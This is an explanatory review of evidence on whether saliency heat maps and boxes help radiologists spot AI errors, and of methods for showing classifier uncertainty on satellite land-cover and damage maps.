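Newer kinds of model do not necessarily have better maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the model's attention map. For three versions of a medical model called MedGemma, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second collection of X-rays, it was about +0.06. Bright patches on the map did not reliably mark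 the evidence behind the answer in either case.

MedGemma's attention also covered the radiologists' boxes less (3.7%) than boxes shifted elsewhere or placed at random (4.2 to 5.2%). Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hardly any of its answers depended on a location in the image.

Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps passed the same location tests, which suggests that the tests were sound. To pass, however, the maps only had to do better than shuffled ones. For one classifier, the map's brightest point was inside the radiologists' outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for shuffled maps.

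### When a blank guess does as well

Photographers tend to put objects near the centre of the frame, so even a map made without using the model may often mark the target. Kuturin and colleagues included three such maps in their comparison: random noise, a blob in the centre and a simple edge map. On 200 altered photographs, the brightest point fell inside the altered region 65% of the time for the edge map and 56% for the centre blob. The edge map beat every real saliency method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs; the best of these, occlusion, scored 60.5%.

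A separate test blurred the regions each map highlighted and measured how far the detector's score fell. Blurring the regions highlighted by occlusion and attention rollout reliably lowered the score more than blurring those highlighted by the random map, but the edge map and the centre blob showed no reliable advantage. A developer who had tested only whether the maps pointed to the right place might have chosen the edge map, which contains no information about the detector.

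No version of Grad-CAM beat the random map in the blurring test, although Grad-CAM had been among the best methods for breast MRI, possibly because signs of AI generation are spread across a photograph as faint texture, while a breast tumour is compact. The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version called 96 of 100 altered photographs real, and no map of those photographs beat the random one. In further tests on that earlier version, replacing regions with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the estimated effect for several maps. Results from one model and one kind of image are therefore a poor guide to another.

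Two saliency methods may also highlight different places in the same image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against accepting whichever map matches their own impression, because that map could only confirm what they already believed. It advises them to report large disagreements between maps to the vendor or technical team and to judge the image independently.

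Designers can reduce the problem by building location into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray classifier that works on patches of the image, so its map comes from the classification itself instead of a separate method. Such a map is less likely to misrepresent what the model used, but if the model has learned to recognise chest drains, the patch with the drain will still be the brightest.

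## What readers do with heat maps and highlighted regions when the AI is wrong

If a classifier has learned to recognise chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, a radiologist who sees a bright spot on the drain in a heat map could know not to trust the classifier's answer. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the promise of heat maps as letting physicians see when a model is using irrelevant parts of an image. This would reduce automation bias, because readers could check the AI's advice before accepting it.

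A heat map could also make wrong advice more convincing. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this might happen. Busy readers may look at the map only to support what they already meant to decide, and a sophisticated display may make the system behind it seem sound.

Each expectation could hold for a different kind of error. Suppose an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy patient. A heat map that is brightest over the shoulder gives the reader a good reason to reject the diagnosis, but one that is brightest over a shadow resembling pneumonia draws the reader's attention to the most misleading part of the image.

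### Heat maps that halved the acceptance of wrong advice

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, European Radiology, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. The recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks.

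Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw some of these wrong recommendations before they had decided and others after a first reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the counts.

| Response to a wrong recommendation | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| The advice came first, and the radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
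| The advice came second, and the radiologist gave up a correct first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists benefited most from heat maps. When the advice came first, they followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations without heat maps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% without heat maps, and with heat maps they still made biased decisions in about one in six altered cases.

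The adjusted analysis suggests a smaller benefit than the raw counts do. Once readers had heat maps, their adjusted odds of following wrong advice were 0.56 times the former level. From the original 36%, that would be a fall to about 24%, rather than 18%.

The planted errors may also have been easier to expose than real ones. The researchers altered only the recommendations, so the heat maps presumably still reflected the model's original calculation. If the model had rated a lesion as highly suspicious and the researchers lowered the category, the map would still have had a strong spot on the lesion, at odds with the milder advice. A natural error seldom offers such a contradiction, because the same faulty calculation produces both the advice and the map. (The contradiction may often have been faint, since the position of a spot does not show whether a lesion belongs in one category or the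 next.)

Another problem is that the session with heat maps always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice. A month's gap makes individual cases harder to remember but does not remove the benefit of practice at reading these images or working with this AI. On the cases with unaltered recommendations, accuracy rose from 86.2% in the first session to 90.1% in the last, and practice could explain part of that gain too. A second group that read the mammograms three times without heat maps would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the heat maps.

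In a later opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a saliency heat map can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, and advises trainees to use it as a reason to look again.

An experiment by Senoner and colleagues, cited in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), provides some independent support for the benefit. Radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they had saliency maps as well as the AI's answer. The maps made them more likely to follow correct answers and to overrule wrong ones.

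### Heat maps that made no measurable difference

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no such benefit. In their online experiment, 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammogram cases, with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Four of the wrong suggestions were too high and four were too low.

One group could see only the suggestions. Another could also open a heat map, and a third could open the heat map and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age. Four more groups had all of this information, and three of them first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

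Radiologists gave the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The heat maps, attributes and videos made no significant difference to their errors, even though the radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where one was available. They rarely looked at the attributes for longer than two seconds.

Some of the gap between 78% and 28% may come from the images, because everyone received the wrong suggestions on the same breasts, and those may have been harder to grade. But difficulty alone would not explain why the radiologists' errors mostly matched the suggestions in direction and size.

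A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heat maps in this experiment, colouring the areas most likely to be diseased. Readers would therefore have had little chance of spotting an AI error from a highlight in an implausible place. Most of the errors were also errors of degree, and a map that correctly marks a mass gives little help in deciding whether the mass belongs in category 3 or category 4.

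The experiment was a pilot with an average of 13 radiologists in each of seven groups. It could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it was less likely to miss an effect as large as the one in Pesapane's raw counts.

### Boxes compared with similar past cases

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays. After opening each X-ray, the physician saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system and could accept, modify or reject it.

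In RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), some physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a "global" explanation, an earlier patient's X-ray showing a typical example of the suggested disease.

Each physician received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. The display also showed a confidence level between 65 and 94%, which the researchers picked at random, so a higher level did not mean the advice was more likely to be right. Radiologists on the research team prepared the explanations by hand, using tighter boxes and more typical examples when the stated confidence was high.

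| Measure | Box | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, physicians did badly with either explanation, and the 2.5-point difference between them was not significant. There were far fewer wrong diagnoses than correct ones, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. If both differences in the table were real, boxes would still be better overall unless more than three quarters of the advice was wrong.

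When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was high (80% or more), and radiologists only if it was low. One possible reason is that a box with high confidence easily persuades non-specialists, while radiologists distrust a comparison with a past case when the confidence is low. The analysis did not cover wrong advice, so it cannot show whether boxes with high confidence also persuaded non-specialists of false diagnoses.

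Physicians spent about four seconds less on advice that came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. This is unsurprising, since comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking at one marked region.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians trusted the AI. Their score, "simple trust", is how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the AI's advice, divided by the time spent considering that advice. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was correct or incorrect. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, warned in RSNA's release that physicians may rely on the AI too much when it points to a specific area.

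The warning is reasonable, but the measure divides by time, so an explanation that takes less time to read scores higher even if physicians accept the advice equally often. When the AI was wrong, physicians shown boxes decided sooner but were not significantly more likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

The type of explanation also did not significantly affect how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have missed the difference in accuracy.

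No group received the diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a box increases or reduces automation bias compared with the diagnosis alone. Bernstein and colleagues made that comparison and found that a box did little to stop radiologists from accepting false alarms.

### Help for physicians who are not radiologists

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) analysed 222 physicians' diagnoses of six chest X-rays. Every X-ray came with correct advice, either with or without an annotation showing where the suggested condition was. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

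With annotations, physicians in internal and emergency medicine did 5.7% better and performed about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists did 3.4% better, which was not statistically significant, although an annotation seemed to make one difficult case much easier for them. Annotations hardly changed either group's confidence.

Non-specialists may gain more because they often don't know where on an X-ray to look. The same lack of knowledge could make it harder for them to reject a misplaced annotation, but this experiment could not test that because all its advice was correct. It also had to exclude a normal X-ray because there was nothing on it to annotate. Boxes and heat maps have the same limitation when an AI misses a disease, because no single region supports a diagnosis of "normal" the way one can support a diagnosis of pneumonia.

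### Heat maps compared directly with boxes

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation, including a heat map, a box, a written report and several combinations. The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the heat map, the box and a diagnosis without an explanation.

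| Quality | Box | Heat map | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.67 | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Complete | 2.91 | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| Helps with speed | 3.36 | 2.06 | 2.64 |
| Usable in practice | 3.55 | 2.42 | 2.64 |

Participants rated the heat map lower than having no explanation at all on everything except completeness. Their favourite format was a box with a written report, which scored 4.18 for ease of understanding. The speed ratings are opinions, since the survey did not compare how long people took with each format.

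Participants also assessed one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis in each format. Across all formats, half of them trusted the AI's wrong diagnoses. The heat map led to the most false diagnoses, but with the box and report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false.

This is the most direct evidence that a heat map may do more harm than a box, but it is weak. Each format was tested with only one wrong diagnosis, so the case shown with the heat map may just have been more deceptive. Only about four of the participants were radiologists. The ratings are more informative and give developers a reason not to assume that a heat map is better than nothing.

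### When the bright spot looks wrong

Readers sometimes reject the AI's advice because its heat map seems misplaced. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes two such cases from a test with eight readers, all of whom had first judged the lesions benign. In one case, the AI wrongly classified a benign lesion as malignant. Six readers thought its heat map highlighted the wrong region, and six kept their correct diagnosis.

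In the other case, the AI correctly called the lesion malignant. Seven readers thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose these cases because they were controversial, so the cases do not show how often this happens. But they show that rejecting the AI's answer when the heat map looks wrong can protect a reader from a false alarm and can also lead the reader to dismiss a cancer.

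A misplaced spot on a heat map is useful evidence of an error only if it is much more common when the AI is wrong than when it is right. That is doubtful for many current maps because they are so inaccurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' box only 41% of the time, even for cancers the model had correctly recognised.

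Suppose an AI reports 100 cancers and is right about 75 of them. At that rate, the brightest point would miss the lesion in about 44 of the 75 correct reports. A reader who rejected every report with a misplaced spot would discard those 44 real cancers to avoid at most 25 false alarms. Readers would do better to re-examine the image when the spot looks misplaced than to reject the diagnosis.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether the spread of a map, from one compact spot to a diffuse pattern, could reveal that the classifier was wrong. It examined natural errors at three sites, using two kinds of classifier and three saliency methods. The relationship between spread and error reversed between sites, so a rule of thumb from one hospital could mislead readers at another. Checking the maps against cases with known answers at each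 hospital helped only with missed findings, and the researchers concluded that developers should use those cases to adjust thresholds and confidence scores instead. The study shows that the maps held little information about errors, but no radiologists took part, so it doesn't show how readers would have responded to them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The source of the errors probably explains much of the disagreement. The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment saw computed maps beside advice that the researchers had altered, so the two could conflict. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a radiologist drew the maps and highlighted plausible areas, and readers had little chance of spotting a mistake from the location alone. The boxes in Prinster's experiment were also drawn by hand. None of the three experiments shows how readers respond when a model makes its own mistake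 and a saliency method then highlights the pixels that contributed to it.

The experienced readers tested by Taib and colleagues coped much better with false marks than with missing ones. Readers can inspect a false bright spot and reject it, but a missed cancer may leave the map blank.

Explanations can help expert readers less, because experts follow wrong advice less often to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested BI-RADS categories without heat maps. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Even without heat maps, Pesapane's breast specialists followed wrong advice much less often than these radiologists did.

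In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the mark but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. Inexperienced readers took the mark as evidence of disease, while very experienced readers could look at the exact spot and recognise a false alarm. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

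The AI's diagnosis may influence readers more than the heat map does. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw an X-ray first on its own, then with a heat map, and then with the AI's diagnosis and confidence. When the AI was right, participants were significantly more accurate after seeing the diagnosis than when they read the X-ray alone. If readers respond mainly to the diagnosis, changing the map may have little effect, which would fit the result of Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

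Researchers also differ in how they count acceptance of wrong advice. When readers see the advice before making their own decision, a wrong answer that matches it may not be automation bias, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. This is especially likely when the planted error is only one category off, since radiologists often disagree by that much. Recording a first reading and then checking whether the reader abandons a correct answer gives clearer evidence of influence. But it may also change readers' behaviour, because those who have committed to an answer may defend it.

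An experiment that records only the BI-RADS category a reader chooses can miss the AI's influence on patient management. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how trainees responded to wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

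A highlighted region can prompt readers to look at the image again, so those who change their answer are not always accepting the AI's output uncritically. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they changed the category because the AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a highlighted region can also merely make readers feel surer.

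### A fairer test

To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to test readers on a real model's mistakes, using heat maps calculated from that model. Each reader would see some cases with the diagnosis alone, some with a box and some with a heat map. The format shown with each image would vary between readers, so that no format always came last or always accompanied the hardest cases. A separate group of readers would examine the images without AI, to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

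A fourth format could pair the diagnosis with an unrelated heat map, such as one from a scrambled model. If readers accepted more wrong diagnoses with this map than with no map, the appearance of a heat map would be enough to persuade them. If readers accepted fewer wrong diagnoses with real maps but not with scrambled ones, they would be using the information in the real maps.

Researchers should report missed targets, false alarms and how often readers rejected correct advice separately. Otherwise, a map that made readers distrust all of the AI's advice, including correct advice, would appear to solve automation bias.

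Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. Suppose a heat map reduced the acceptance of wrong advice from 36 to 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 330 decisions on wrong advice for each format, and more in practice, because decisions by the same reader tend to be alike. Pesapane's team had 180. A good model makes few mistakes, so researchers would have to collect its natural errors from a large archive.

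## Showing classifier uncertainty on satellite and aerial maps

Land-cover classifiers label every pixel of a satellite image, so their uncertainty can be mapped directly. A classifier that gives a whole X-ray one label needs a separate saliency method to show a location. Google's Dynamic World, for example, is a land-cover classifier that calculates a probability for each of nine classes, such as water and built-up land, at every pixel. Most maps made this way show only the most likely class.

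### How solid colours hide doubt

The classifier first calculates a raw score s for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class) = exp(s of that class) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all classes

Raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 become probabilities of about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The program gives the pixel the colour of the class with the highest probability and usually discards the rest. A pixel that is 99% likely to be forest and one that is 40% likely therefore get the same green. Similarly, damage maps often colour each building's outline by its most likely grade of damage.

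Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, report that Dynamic World's labels for 2020 agreed with experts' labels 73.8% of the time. The map's solid colours don't show where the two may differ. Dynamic World does publish its probabilities, but only 17 of 87 datasets made with machine learning in the catalogues of Google Earth Engine, a platform for satellite data, came with any estimate of uncertainty.

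A published confidence layer can also mislead. WorldCereal, a global crop map, derives its confidence layer from the probability of the winning class. Its makers warn that this layer "does not reflect actual accuracy" (quoted in Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data).

### Two pixels and three measures

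A designer who wants to show doubt must first reduce each pixel's list of probabilities to one number. The simplest choice is the highest probability. Another is the margin, the highest probability minus the second highest. The third is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. With three classes, its maximum is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. The table compares pixel A, from a land-cover map, with pixel B, from a map of earthquake damage.

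| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Forest 0.50, crops 0.30, housing 0.20 | Intact roof 0.50, damaged roof 0.49, bare ground 0.01 |
| Highest probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.07 bits |

Pixels A and B are equally uncertain when measured by highest probability. A is more uncertain by entropy, because three classes remain plausible, but B is more uncertain by margin, because a very small change in the probabilities could change its label. An analyst checking whether roofs are damaged would want to see B first, but a layer coloured by entropy would make B look more certain than A.

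Some Canadian forest maps use a ratio instead of a difference. Their classifier has many decision trees that vote for a class, and the score is 100 × (1 − the runner-up's votes ÷ the winner's votes). If the votes matched the probabilities above, A would score 40 and B would score 2.

All three measures show where the label might be wrong, so a searcher who relies on them can miss a rare target. Suppose a roof has a 92% chance of being intact and an 8% chance of being damaged. Its highest probability is 0.92, its margin 0.84 and its entropy 0.40 bits, so any of these layers would show it as fairly certain. But if only 1% of roofs are damaged, this one is eight times as likely to be damaged as the average roof. A score map of the "damaged" class would make it stand out.

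### Noisy images and unfamiliar places

A classification can be uncertain because the image data are noisy, for instance where haze or a missed cloud obscures the ground. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance when its training data included nothing like the place shown. The difference matters to an analyst because a clearer image can resolve aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty calls for local training examples or a person who knows the area.

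A single model's probabilities cannot distinguish a pixel that fits several classes well from one that fits every class badly. Softmax computes them from only the differences between raw scores, so low scores of −8.0, −8.5 and −8.9 give the same probabilities (0.50, 0.30 and 0.20) as high scores with the same differences. The probabilities must add up to 1 even if the pixel shows something the map has no class for, such as a solar farm.

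One remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a roof is damaged. If both give 50%, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average. Both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one model gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits measures the models' disagreement, a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

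Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a better sign of error than agreement is of accuracy. Sialelli and colleagues point out that the models usually share the same training data and differ only in their random starting values. If the data misrepresent a region, all the models learn the same mistake and agree on it. An ensemble also takes a lot of computation, since every model has to process every pixel. One global map of tree height needed ten passes over the whole world.

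A better test is to leave an entire region out of the training data, then check whether the estimated uncertainty rises there and matches the actual errors. Testing on scattered pixels from regions included in the training data is much easier to pass. Sialelli and colleagues suggest publishing another map that shows where developers checked the uncertainty estimates directly, where they tested them only by leaving out a region, and where nobody has checked them. An analyst could then see whether a low uncertainty estimate had been tested.

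### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier that produces probabilities and does not require retraining:

1. Set aside some pixels with known labels that played no part in training.
2. For each one, subtract the probability of the correct class from 1. The result is large when the classifier did badly.
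3. Sort the results and find the cut-off. With n pixels and an accepted error rate of α, it is the result at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 pixels and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new pixel, include every class for which 1 minus its probability does not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25. Pixel A gets "forest or crops" and pixel B gets "intact or damaged". Singh and colleagues map the number of labels in each set. A and B would look the same on such a map because each has two labels.

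A set can also contain zero classes. With a cut-off of 0.45, a class would need a probability of at least 0.55 to be included, and neither A nor B has such a class. Singh and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the pixel differs from the training data, but B's set would be empty because of a near tie. An empty set means high uncertainty in either case, so a colour scale that starts at zero would give some of the most uncertain pixels the colour for the lowest uncertainty.

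As with calibrated confidence labels, the guarantee holds only on average, so the sets may be much less reliable in one region or for a rare class. If 1% of roofs are damaged, the sets could leave out "damaged" for every damaged roof without breaking the guarantee. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but then they need enough known examples of the rare class.

The guarantee also requires the new pixels to resemble those in the calibration set, so a change of season or continent can invalidate the error rate. Singh and colleagues calibrated and tested their Dynamic World sets on 409 labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels. These images contain over 100 million pixels, but neighbouring pixels are so alike that they provide far less independent evidence than 100 million unrelated pixels would.

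Label sets, like alarm grades, are most useful when each kind leads to a different action. In a South African case study, Singh and colleagues mapped invasive trees that threaten the water supply. Their label sets held 1.53 labels on average and contained the right one 92% of the time. Managers could send clearing teams to pixels where "pine" was the only label and inspectors to pixels where it was one of several. Uncertainty was high for farmland and towns, which was appropriate because the training data covered only natural land.

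*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to whole aerial photographs of emergencies. One photograph showed a road accident in light that made it resemble a fire, and it received both "Fire" and "TrafficCollision" as labels. The paper evaluates the label sets by their size and by how often they contain the right label, and proposes that experts examine images with several labels. Neither measure shows whether a dispatcher would make better decisions with two labels than with one.

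### Drawing doubt over a real image

Kneusel and Mozer trace several ways of displaying a classifier's uncertainty to earlier mapping research: whitening to Hengl and Toomanian, reduced saturation to MacEachren, toggling between maps to Van der Wel, and animation to Bastin. The table also lists texture and two kinds of colour scheme. All these methods were easier to design for plain maps than for photographs.

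| Method | What the viewer sees | Cost over real imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Class colours fade towards white as doubt grows | Doubtful ground can pass for cloud, snow or a pale roof |
| Reduced saturation | Class colours fade towards grey | Doubtful areas merge with a greyscale photograph, and dull classes look doubtful everywhere |
| Side-by-side maps | Classes on one map, doubt on another | The image stays clear, but small objects are hard to match by eye |
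| Toggling | The two maps alternate in one place | Positions match, but the viewer has to remember the hidden map |
| Animation | Doubtful pixels keep changing class | Flicker makes small objects hard to inspect |
| Texture | Hatching or a grid grows stronger with doubt | The pattern covers small objects and can resemble ploughed fields |
| Two-variable colours | Each mixture of class and doubt has its own colour | The colours replace those of the image, and the legend is long |
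| Merging palette | Similar classes share one colour where doubt is high | Details disappear in the places that may need checking |

Whitening mixes the class colour with white in proportion to the doubt. Suppose forest is dark green, with red, green and blue values of 0, 0.6 and 0, and cropland is yellow, with values of 1, 0.9 and 0. At 80% doubt, the green becomes 0.8, 0.92 and 0.8, and the yellow becomes 1, 0.98 and 0.8. Both are now nearly identical off-whites, so the viewer can see that the label is doubtful but can hardly tell which class it shows.

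To make the animation, a program picks a new label for every pixel in each frame at random, according to the probabilities. Pixel A would be forest in half the frames, crops in 30% and housing in 20%. A target with a probability of 10% would appear in one frame in ten on average, so it would have a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten frames. Picking each pixel's label independently also produces speckle that no real landscape has, because a classifier that mistakes one part of a field for forest will probably make the same mistake in the rest of it.

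Maps that use colour to show both land-cover class and uncertainty soon run out of distinguishable colours, since nine classes with three levels of uncertainty need 27 colours. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (2021) cites research in which schemes with more than nine classes would have required viewers to memorise the legend. It also cites an experiment by Retchless and Brewer in which patterns conveyed uncertainty significantly better than any of the colour changes they tested.

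*Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, by Correll, Moritz and Heer, describes palettes that use fewer colours for more uncertain data. A palette might show eight levels of a quantity where uncertainty is low, then four, two and finally one where it is highest. This takes 15 colours, compared with 32 for a full grid of eight levels and four grades of uncertainty. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) describes the legend as a fan, with many colours along the outer edge and fewer towards the point. The natural order of a quantity determines which levels to merge, but for named classes the designer has to choose the groups, such as merging "oak" and "pine" into "forest".

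In an online experiment by Correll and colleagues, people gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-variable maps. The palettes therefore suit a planner who should not base decisions on weak data. In a search for damage, however, merging "damaged roof" and "intact roof" into "roof" would hide pixel B, where a second look is most worthwhile. Blanking out all doubtful pixels, a common practice before publishing a map, would also hide it.

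In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) describe two conflicting purposes for displaying uncertainty. Sometimes viewers want to see the uncertainty itself, as when an analyst looks for places to check. At other times it should act as noise that stops viewers from seeing patterns the data do not support. To test the second purpose, the researchers adapted the colour-blindness test in which a number is hidden among coloured dots. Viewers should be able to see the number on the map when the difference between its regions and the background is statistically sound, but not when the difference could easily be chance.

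They compared a plain map, a two-variable map, a merging palette and two designs based on random draws. One of those last two divides each region into small cells and colours each cell using a separate draw, roughly like Bastin's animation but with the draws shown side by side instead of in sequence. The maps based on random draws hid the spurious patterns, but the two-variable maps did not. A field or a large building has enough pixels to divide into cells, but a vehicle does not.

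### What people read as uncertainty

In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (2012), MacEachren, Roth and colleagues tested whether a faded colour suggests doubt, as designers often assume. The 72 participants, who studied or worked with maps, each rated sets of three symbols, ordered from certain to uncertain, on a scale from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical).

| Average rating | Ways of varying a symbol |
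|---|---|
| Above 5 | Fuzziness, distance from a centre point, lightness |
| 4 to 5 | Arrangement, size, transparency |
| Below 4 | Saturation, hue, orientation, shape |

Saturation worked poorly for showing uncertainty, although earlier writers had often recommended it. People found it logical for lighter symbols, but not darker ones, to represent less certain information.

The screen labelled which end of each set was uncertain, so the ratings measure whether a symbol seems suitable once its meaning is known. In a second experiment, 30 people compared two map regions with nine symbols each and chose the region that was less certain overall. They were equally accurate and fast with fuzziness and lightness. They took 3.1 seconds on average with simple geometric symbols and 3.8 seconds with pictorial ones, such as a smiling or frowning face, with no overall difference in accuracy. All the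 symbols were separate points on plain backgrounds. Over a photograph, a fuzzy edge may look like poor focus and a light patch may look like a bright surface.

*How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014) is the broadest review of the evidence, covering 44 user studies from 34 publications, six of them on remote sensing or land cover. Kinkeldey and colleagues advise against using saturation to show uncertainty, because it did worse than the alternatives in several studies, and favour lightness, hue, transparency and texture. In one land-cover study, people preferred saturation even though they did poorly with it, so analysts' preferences are an unreliable basis for choosing a display.

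Most comparisons found no significant difference between side-by-side maps and a combined one. Side-by-side maps worked well for reading single values, but in one study people ranked several places less accurately with them, probably because they had to look back and forth. In the one study on speed that the review cites, people read combined maps faster. In another study, toggling between maps led to less accurate estimates than viewing them side by side, and in a further study an interactive toggle did no better than static maps. Animation seldom beat a still picture, though one research team thought it gave a good first impression of an unfamiliar dataset.

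A few levels of uncertainty are probably enough. In experiments with lines, people could tell apart about four levels of grey or blur and three levels of dashing. Kinkeldey and colleagues found that a grid of visual noise laid over a land-cover map worked for up to six levels. An early study combined 15 levels of data with 15 of uncertainty, and people read the resulting 225 colours poorly.

The studies also had different results on whether uncertain areas should be light or dark. People find light shades more natural, but in research by Leitner and Buttenfield, they answered most accurately when darker shades showed higher uncertainty. Both results can be true if darker shades make uncertain areas easier to notice. Someone looking for those areas may therefore do better with darker shades, provided that the legend is clear.

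Kinkeldey and colleagues warn against treating their conclusions as settled. Laboratory studies had a median of 31 participants, mostly students, and the tasks varied so much that the same method could succeed in one study and fail in another.

### Decisions made with uncertainty maps

Reading uncertainty correctly is only a first step towards using it well. In *Cartographic Guidelines on the Visualization of Attribute Accuracy*, Leitner and Buttenfield asked people to make a realistic choice of sites for a conservation park and an airport in an area full of wetlands whose mapped boundaries and types were not equally certain. More recent experiments have measured caution and trust.

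In *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020), people became more cautious when maps of air pollution included uncertainty. They best matched their choices to the risk they were willing to take when they saw several small maps, each showing one possible outcome, and could count how many showed bad air at a given place. The same layout could show an analyst ten possible versions of a damage map, but each would have to be small, which is a serious drawback when the targets are small too.

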